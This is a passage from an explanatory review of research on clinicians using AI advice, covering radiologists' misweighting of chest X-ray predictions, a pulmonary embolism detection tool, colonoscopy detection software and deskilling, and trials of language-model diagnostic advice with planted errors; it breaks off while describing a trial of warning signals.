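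If a radiologist gives her own evidence its full weight (d = 1), under-weighting the AI's prediction cannot do this kind of harm by itself. Suppose instead that the AI had detected a second, unrelated sign of pneumonia, so that 69% was the correct answer. A radiologist who gave the prediction half its proper weight would reach 57%. With any weight between 0 and 1, her estimate falls between her original one and the correct one. If that moves her across the 50% line, the correct estimate must be across it too, so she only changes her decision when the full evidence supports the change. She will miss some useful changes, but on average she is no worse off than without the advice.

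Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she has seen a clear shadow and put this patient's probability of pneumonia at 60%, and the AI gives 30%. The model usually gives a much higher score when a patient with such a shadow has pneumonia, so its 30% is evidence against the disease, and she should lower her estimate. But if she compares the 30% only with the starting point of 20%, she will treat it as new, mild evidence for pneumonia and raise her estimate.

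To test the formula, the researchers estimated what a perfect reasoner would have concluded in each case by training a machine learning model to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They then compared several versions of the formula with the probabilities radiologists gave after seeing the AI's predictions. The version with both mistakes fitted much better than the alternatives, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.87. It correctly predicted that radiologists would raise their probabilities after seeing an unsure AI prediction, whereas a perfect reasoner, or one who only under-weighted the AI, would have lowered them. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main comparison.

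A weight as low as 0.26 limits the damage from double counting. In the pneumonia example, the radiologist's estimate would rise from 43% to 50% instead of to 69%. But the low weight limits the benefit of good advice just as much. The table sorts the readings by how the AI's evidence, taken alone, compares with what it added to the radiologist's view.

| The AI's evidence, taken alone | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's answer with AI |
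|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not overstated | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Points the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Radiologists' accuracy improved a lot on a quarter of the readings and fell slightly on the rest, so the average change across the three rows, weighted by their share of readings, is almost exactly zero.

Radiologists gave AI too little weight here, while those in the mammography experiments often repeated its wrong ratings. The tasks and the form of the advice differed, but a radiologist can also give advice too little weight on average and still be swayed by it in cases where they shouldn't be, as the table shows.

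Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles (RSNA, 2025). Others in the group have run a related experiment on fact-checking.

### Objections to the experiment

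CheXpert is a research model from 2019. A better model would probably give fewer predictions in the middle of the range, where the advice did harm. It might also mark the suspicious region, so a radiologist could check whether the model was responding to the same shadow she had seen. But she still wouldn't know how much the prediction adds to her own reading, so double counting could remain a problem with a newer model, though the experiment can't show how large it would be.

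The radiologists may have tried less hard than usual because the cases were old and no patient's care depended on the answers, but two results are evidence against this. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the offer did not significantly change the effect of the AI. The participants were also about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for real patients.

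A more serious limit is that the radiologists had little experience with the software. They saw examples of its output and its published accuracy, but they did not spend months learning which of its predictions turned out to be right. With that experience, radiologists might get better at combining its predictions with their own judgment, or they might just trust it more.

The reference standard was the opinion of five experts, who can all make the same mistake. They had also read the clinical history. This put the AI model, which never saw the history, at a disadvantage, and it could make the radiologists who received the history look more accurate than they were. The main findings held when the researchers used the other participants' answers as the standard, when they kept only the cases on which the panel was clear, and when they lowered the panel's threshold to 30%. However, all of these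 alternatives rely on radiologists' opinions rather than on what later happened to the patient.

### Which radiologists gain from advice

The average effect could be zero even if the advice helps some radiologists a great deal. If a hospital could identify them beforehand, it could give the software only to them.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants across 15 chest findings. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the advice helped or hurt. The sample was varied enough that such effects could have shown up. According to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2024), the radiologists had between 1 and 45 years of experience, and of the 136 who answered a survey, 35 specialised in chest radiology and 73 had used AI tools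 before. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists did resist planted wrong suggestions best, but using advice well also requires accepting correct suggestions.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists, looking at two other traits. The first was ability, measured as accuracy without AI. The second was the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and her accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% confident on average but right 80% of the time has a gap of 10 percentage points. Martin calls a small gap good calibration. This is a looser test than the usual one, because a radiologist could pass it by being overconfident on some cases and underconfident on others.

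If a radiologist happened to read one case badly without AI, that reading would lower her measured ability and also make the AI's advice look more helpful on that case. To avoid distorting the comparison in this way, Martin estimated each radiologist's traits from all her other cases.

Across the 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. These figures are higher than the 70% of treatment decisions that Agarwal and colleagues report as correct, partly because Martin counted only whether the radiologist's and the panel's estimates were on the same side of 50%. The gain from AI advice was 0.69 percentage points larger for radiologists one standard deviation lower in ability, holding calibration constant, and 0.49 points larger for those one standard deviation better calibrated, holding ability constant.

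Neither trait predicted much alone. The association for ability was about half as large and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the one for calibration was practically zero. This is likely because more accurate radiologists also tended to be better calibrated. They had less to gain from the AI but were better able to gain it, so the effects of the two traits offset each other. This also means that the radiologists who should benefit most, those who make many mistakes and know that they do, are fairly rare.

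The evidence is not strong, although it makes sense that a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong would take advice at the right moments. With the usual measure of calibration, the association was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Neither trait had a statistically significant association in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one that Yu and colleagues used. Martin had not registered the analysis in advance, and had co-written the earlier study of amateurs whose results it set out to extend. The differences are also too small to help much in deciding who should get the software.

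### Pulmonary embolism in a working hospital system

Radiologists in ordinary practice may use the same AI tool for years, and their decisions affect patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied the use of one such tool in an American academic health system. The tool is designed to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs and can kill quickly without treatment. When doctors suspect an embolism, they order a CT scan with contrast dye, which makes the blood vessels look bright. The radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps in those vessels.

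The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024. Eight hospitals and clinics introduced the software between 2019 and 2022, and AI predictions are available for 53,880 of the scans. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious region. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the software worked more as a check during reading than as triage.

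Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. This gap mostly reflects prevalence, because the software flagged only about one scan in ten. The software alone reported a clot in 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone did in 1.6%. These disagreements were about equally common, but the first kind makes up a much larger share of the flagged scans than the second does of the unflagged ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues instead conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily.

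High agreement also doesn't show that radiologists were following the software, since they might have reached the same answer without it. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the software arrived and 10.3% afterwards. The rate could have stayed this steady because the software changed very little, or because the diagnoses it added were about equal in number to the false alarms it prevented.

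The override rate changed more clearly. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Worry about legal liability for a missed clot could also have led them to reject fewer flags. The study has no independent reference standard, so it can't show whether the drop reflects good learning or growing over-reliance.

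The share of flags rejected also varied between radiologists, from almost none to half. Many of them read very few scans, which makes these extremes less meaningful. The 44 who read the least had 300 scans between them, which would normally contain about 32 flags, fewer than one each. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0% (p = 0.037). Years of experience again made no clear difference.

Radiologists who opened the preview for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who rarely opened it and those who opened it most often both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely open the preview rely on their own judgement and pass over the alerts, while those who open it most often examine the AI's evidence closely and find reasons to reject it. If so, the same override rate can come from ignoring the advice or from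 checking it carefully, and a hospital that monitors only overrides could not tell which.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe patient deaths as roughly unchanged after the software arrived, but their figures show deaths within 30 days rising from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75% over the same period, so the patients may well have been sicker. The rise in deaths is therefore weak evidence that the software did harm, but the figures also cannot show that it was harmless.

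Second scans give some evidence of who was right when the radiologist and the software disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI prediction, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When only the radiologist had seen a clot on the first scan, both found no clot on 54% of the second scans, and the radiologist alone saw one again on 31%. When the software had flagged a clot and the radiologist had rejected the flag, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both found one on 31%.

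These percentages appear to come from only about 48 patients in the first group and 26 in the second. A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong, because a clot can dissolve with treatment. Even when the radiologist and the software had both seen a clot at first, both saw one again on only 36% of the second scans. The rejected flags are more worrying, because in about eight of the 26 patients (31%), the radiologist and the software both saw a clot on the second scan. The radiologist may have missed it the first time, or it may have formed between the two scans.

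## Colonoscopy: better detection with AI and the question of lost skill

The pulmonary embolism study followed radiologists for years after they began using the software, but it could not show how well they would have read the scans without it. Colonoscopy offers better evidence, because in some centres the same doctors work with detection software on some days and without it on others. Many clinicians fear deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Direct evidence of deskilling is much scarcer. Sánchez reviewed the literature on AI and clinical reasoning and found one study, from four Polish colonoscopy centres.

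### Boxes on a live video

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly drawing the camera back. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and can usually remove them on the spot. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* reports that endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of flat or very small ones.

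Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. The software can analyse only what the endoscopist brings into view, so it will miss a polyp that stays hidden behind a fold. In radiology, by contrast, the radiologist and the software work from the same finished image.

The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. But nobody knows how many adenomas the patients really had, so the rate also depends heavily on who the patients are. In the Polish study it was 35.6% for patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% for younger ones.

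### More adenomas, mostly small ones

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, or 8 more patients in every 100. They found advanced neoplasia (cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancers) in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it, or about 1 more in every 100. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a more recent analysis of 48 trials, estimates that detection rates were 26% higher with ENDO-AID, the software in the Polish study, and 15% higher with GI Genius, a rival product.

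Much of the gain comes from diminutive adenomas (5 mm or less), few of which would ever become dangerous. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at centres that already found many adenomas, the extra ones were mainly diminutive, and both groups had about the same detection rate for advanced adenomas. Results conflict across analyses for sessile serrated lesions, which are flat and pale and can also turn into cancer. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that endoscopists using the software also remove 11% to 39% more polyps that had no potential to become cancer.

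According to the same review, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline favouring the software, but after many public comments it decided to make no recommendation either way, as the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique recounts in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*.

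For endoscopists working alone, finding more adenomas has meant fewer cancers later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, explain why this may not hold with AI assistance. A high detection rate probably predicts fewer cancers because it is a sign of careful, complete inspection. Software that points out tiny adenomas already on the screen can raise the rate without making the inspection any more complete.

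The benefit is also less reliable outside trials. At Stanford, Zhou's hospital, the detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the outpatient unit stopped using it.

### Four Polish centres before and after AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied centres that had joined ACCEPT, a large trial of detection software in bowel cancer screening. The centres introduced the software in November and December 2021. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

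The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average.

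Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

The missing adenomas seem to have been mostly minor ones. Endoscopists found 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers show no sign of a serious loss, but they are too small to rule one out.

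### What else changed that winter

The fall in detection after the software was introduced may have had other causes. On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the free capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, even with 100 left out at each centre. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, but the study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from those who came in the autumn. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers detection, but included more men, which raises it. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods, so the researchers could only partly adjust for it.

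The fall was also very uneven. The later rates in this table come from subtracting each centre's earlier counts from its totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

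If every centre had kept its earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 44 more patients, and Centre 3 accounts for roughly half of that shortfall. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Siddique concludes that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues also mention regression to the mean, which means that a centre that has had an unusually good few months will probably do worse in the next few. That could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it is a poor explanation for the overall fall, because the centres were selected for belonging to ACCEPT, not for recent high detection rates.

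The detection rate on AI days is harder to explain as a simple loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20%. If the endoscopists had lost only their unaided ability, their rate with the software on should have been around 34%, a fifth above their original rate. Instead it was 25.3%, lower than before they had any software. The heavier workload or the change in patients may have reduced detection both with and without AI. Or the endoscopists may have inspected the bowel less carefully even with the software running, so that fewer polyps came into view for it to mark. The data cannot separate these explanations. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that detection fell, but much weaker evidence that AI was the reason. In a later reply to letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating.

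### Were the control groups in earlier trials weakened?

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, on how lost skill could also bias trials of the software. In many trials, the same endoscopists examine some patients with the software and others without it. If using the software makes them worse when they work without it, the control group no longer represents ordinary colonoscopy, and the software will look better than it is.

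The Polish figures show how much this could matter. After the software arrived, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points. A trial would have reported only this comparison. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the rate before the software arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant.

In the worst case, if every control group in the 44 trials had lost 6 points in the same way, only 2 of the 8 points of average benefit would remain. Zhou objects that the argument is hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the endoscopists in the control group had been using AI. Researchers could test Mori's argument with data they already have. If Mori is right, then in trials whose endoscopists had never used the software before, the control group's detection rate should start out unaffected and gradually fall as the trial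 goes on.

### A Japanese hospital with no decline

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its examination rooms had detection software, and staff divided patients equally between the rooms. After matching patients on their characteristics, the researchers compared 2,356 examinations that used the software with 2,356 that didn't.

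They divided the endoscopists into low and high detectors, using a cutoff of 25% for their detection rates before the software arrived. They then tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when an examination goes better than expected and falls when it goes worse. With the software, both groups improved. Without it, the high detectors also improved over time, and the low detectors stayed about the same.

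This is almost the reverse of the Polish pattern, in which the centres with the highest rates lost the most. Regression to the mean cannot explain the Japanese result, because it would have lowered the rates of endoscopists with high detection rates. But endoscopists could have improved over three years for many other reasons, and that improvement could hide a modest loss from using AI. The study had no comparison group that never used the software, so it cannot show how much the endoscopists would have improved without it.

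*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the findings reassuring and suggests that skilled endoscopists learn from the software while weaker ones may need separate teaching. It also notes that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners, and had developers of the software on its team. The editorial contrasts these results with a Polish decline "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all 19 of the Polish endoscopists were experienced.

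More worryingly, Henry and East found that endoscopists without the software in the Japanese data had detected more large adenomas, more high-grade ones, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. Henry and East suggest that the boxes may draw endoscopists' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones.

Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the software to make much difference. They think it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some way the matching missed. The figures in the reply weaken the case for distraction more than the group points out. High-grade adenomas are given as 4.6% without the software and 3.0% with it, but the counts are 79 and 72, nearly equal shares of two groups of 2,356 patients. The percentages would make sense as shares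 of all the polyps found. In that case, the extra small polyps found with the software would lower the percentage even if endoscopists missed nothing important. The difference in cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to dismiss.

### Taking the software away again

In the Polish and Japanese studies, endoscopists were still using the software for some of their patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined performance after the software was removed altogether. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, an outcome that does not need a pathologist's confirmation.

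| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists did better while they had the software. Their detection rate after removal looks higher than at the start mainly because the three who had found the fewest polyps did very few of the later examinations. Once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists, almost no improvement remained, so the software seems to have helped them without teaching them much. The experienced endoscopists hardly changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after removal were 7% lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower falls outside that range, but the two studies counted different things and the Polish estimate is also uncertain.

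Pedersen and colleagues, who include Mori, suggest that both results could be right if the effect fades once the software is gone. An endoscopist who works with boxes on Monday may search less actively without them on Tuesday, then recover after a few weeks with no boxes. This would also fit the speed of the Polish decline. Doctors with decades of practice could easily change how they pay attention within three months, but it would be strange for them to lose an ability that quickly.

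### How much of the search endoscopists hand over

Whether software can erode a skill should depend on how much people rely on it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software. None relied on it alone. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every box the software drew and felt less afraid of missing something. Mid-career endoscopists searched for themselves, used the software as a backup, and had learned to ignore its false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists found the boxes distracting and stopped using the software, though several tried it again every few months to see if it had improved.

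False alarms strongly affected this trust. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them brief and caused by folds in the lining or by bowel contents. They suggest that trials show larger benefits than everyday practice because a trial protocol keeps endoscopists using the software, but otherwise they can ignore it or switch it off.

With so few people at each career stage, these are ideas for larger studies to test. But they raise a question about the Polish results, because endoscopists with 28 years' experience were the ones who trusted the software least and handed over the least work in the Canadian interviews. The Polish centres switched the software on automatically, so their endoscopists had less choice about seeing the boxes, but they could still have ignored them.

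### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning the wrong habit

People use "deskilling" for several different problems. One is that an expert loses an ability she once had. In that case, her unaided results should fall below her earlier level and stay there until she practises again. The Norwegian results are evidence against this kind of loss in experienced endoscopists, at least after some months of using AI.

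A trainee who always has the software may never acquire the ability. Detecting this requires comparing her with trainees who learned without AI, because she has no earlier skill level to compare against. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of those who had trained with the software. But the study covered only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could account for the result.

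Endoscopists may also keep their ability but search less effectively. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on and more often mistook normal lining for polyps. They worry that endoscopists will start looking for the software's boxes instead of polyps. That would be especially harmful with serrated lesions, which the software may not mark.

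However, a change in how someone searches need not be bad. In another letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If the software reliably spots what is on the screen, an endoscopist can put more effort into bringing hidden parts of the bowel into view. They see a danger only where hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. This is plausible, but the low detection rate on AI days in Poland does not suggest that endoscopists there used the freed attention well.

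### A trial that could settle the dispute

Most trials of detection software randomly assign patients, which shows whether the software helps during an examination. To find out how it affects endoscopists' skill, researchers would have to randomly assign endoscopists, or whole centres, to work with or without the software for a year or more. Both groups would have the same busy winters and changes in patients, so researchers would not mistake the effect of a suspended screening programme for an effect of AI.

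Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist spends one period with the software and another without. Such trials need fewer participants, but any lasting effect of the software could carry over into the period without it and distort the comparison. Including a separate group that never uses the software would avoid this problem. The trial should also measure unaided colonoscopies before the software is introduced, on occasional days without it during regular use, and for several months after its removal. A drop in detection that appears only during regular use would suggest a habit, while one that persists after removal would suggest a lost skill. Trainees would need their own comparison.

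Detection rates alone would not be enough, because they vary with the patients. Every endoscopist could also search the same set of recorded examinations, in which experts have marked every polyp. The trial should also record inspection times and count serrated lesions. By the standard sample-size formula, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group for an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the Polish one, and about 3,400 for a difference half that size. It would actually need more, because examinations by the same endoscopist tend to resemble each other.

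ACCEPT was not designed to answer this question. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, points to ACCEPT for evidence on whether detection software prevents cancers and deaths. But in the Polish centres, the same endoscopists work with the software on some days and without it on others. If using the software makes them worse at working without it, ACCEPT will also overstate the software's benefit.

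## Language-model advice to doctors, in test cases and in clinics

The boxes and marks in endoscopy and radiology appear whether or not the doctor asks for them. To use a chatbot built on a large language model, the doctor has to decide to ask, describe the patient in writing, and read several paragraphs in reply. A doctor who feels sure of her diagnosis may never ask. The model also receives only what she types, so it cannot take into account a swollen lymph node she overlooked. Mammography software, in contrast, analyses the same image as the radiologist and can find what she missed.

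A written answer usually names the findings that support a diagnosis, so the doctor can check them against the patient's record, which she can't do with a probability alone. But well-written reasons can persuade her of something false. Sánchez suspects that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely because it can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

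Some evidence suggests that the form of a language model's advice affects doctors' accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with a language model's advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. Advice in the form of a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. One possible reason is that a list offers several plausible conclusions without the reasoning a doctor could check for errors.

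### Doctors with GPT-4, doctors without it, and GPT-4 alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial from late 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. The trial split 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, into two equal groups. One group could use ChatGPT as well as their usual references, and the other had only the references. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

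For each case, the doctors gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used the model scored the answers. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher with the model, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. Doctors with the model also took slightly less time per case, but chance could explain that difference.

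The researchers themselves also gave the cases to GPT-4 three times. Its median score was 92%, and in the adjusted comparison it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (confidence interval 2 to 30).

The doctors may have seen worse answers than the ones that scored 92%, so they did not necessarily ignore good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, and it contained the whole case and all the questions. The doctors typed whatever they thought useful. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software.

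The scoring may also have favoured the model. A missing answer earned no points, and a language model will fill in every box, while a doctor with ten minutes per case may leave some blank. Part of the gap could therefore come from more complete answers rather than better diagnoses. The confidence interval is also wide, since the model's result rests on only three attempts at six cases.

### Changing the training, the prompt and the timing

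Researchers have since tested several ways to make this kind of help more useful. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with 60 doctors who already had AI training. Another trial by Goh's group gave doctors GPT-4 for decisions about patient care as information arrived in stages, and found a modest improvement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) discusses this work and concludes that the benefits may be larger when doctors have AI training or work collaboratively with the software to reach a diagnosis.

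That would be good evidence of augmentation, but it would not show that the gap in the 2024 trial has closed. The gap would close only if doctors using the model scored as well as the model does alone on the same cases. For synergy, they would have to score better than the model, which means recognising the parts of its answer that are wrong. Better prompts improve the model's advice, but they do not make doctors better at recognising its errors.

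Designers can also change when suggestions appear. The copilot in the 2026 simulation listens to the consultation and makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient. An early suggestion can prompt a question she would not have thought of while the patient is still there to answer it. But it can also fix her attention on the model's first suggestion before she has an idea of her own, and the study reported a sign of over-reliance. The MASAI trial avoided this by hiding the AI's marks on mammograms until the radiologist had read the images.

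*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that patients used before they saw a specialist. To check whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than guessing, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. However, the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored PreA, in which case it could not have improved their diagnoses either.

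### Trained doctors and planted errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors who have learned to expect mistakes. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically.

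Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, the doctor could choose to open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o and could also use ordinary references. One group of 22 doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The protocol called for subtle errors that mattered clinically but that a trained doctor could identify.

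| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points on each case where they appeared. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors could not have misled the rest, so the doctors who consulted it may have lost closer to 40 points.

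The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. The training may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It compared flawed advice with sound advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors who received the errors would have done better with no advice.

### From planted errors to expected harm

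In the trial, the researchers deliberately gave doctors in the second group wrong advice in half of their cases. A high error rate is sensible in an experiment, because if the advice had been wrong in only one case in a hundred, 22 doctors reading six cases each would rarely have seen an error. The 14-point loss therefore measures how susceptible doctors are to errors. Estimating the harm in practice also requires knowing how often the model is wrong.

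Suppose that sound advice adds 10 points to a doctor's score on a case, and wrong advice takes away 18. These are invented figures, but they are consistent with the 28-point difference between sound and wrong advice in the trial. If *e* is the share of cases with wrong advice, then:

average effect of the advice = (1 − e) · 10 − e · 18 = 10 − 28e

Compared with having no advice, the doctor would lose 4 points on average if the advice were wrong 50% of the time, as in the trial. She would break even at an error rate of 36% and gain 7.2 points at 10%, even though each error would mislead her just as badly.

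The break-even point depends heavily on how much sound advice helps, which the trial did not measure. If sound advice raised doctors' scores by only 2 points, and wrong advice still left them 28 points lower than sound advice did, advice would do more harm than good once about 7% of it was wrong. To judge whether a model will help its doctors, a hospital therefore needs to know how often the model is wrong about the hospital's own patients and how well the doctors score without it.

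Even then, each loss could be larger or smaller than in the trial. As with the planted errors in mammography, real errors tend to fall on harder cases, where the doctor has less accuracy to lose. They may also be harder to spot than planted errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. The trial's high error rate could also have put the doctors on their guard, since someone who has just caught two mistakes will probably read the next answer more carefully than someone who has seen fifty good answers in a row. If so, the trial would underestimate how badly a rare error misleads a doctor.

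An average score also gives a point lost on a harmless condition the same weight as a point lost on a heart attack. A model that makes few errors could still do serious harm if most of them occurred in emergencies.

### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a way of warning doctors about doubtful advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For all the doctors, the recommendations in three cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

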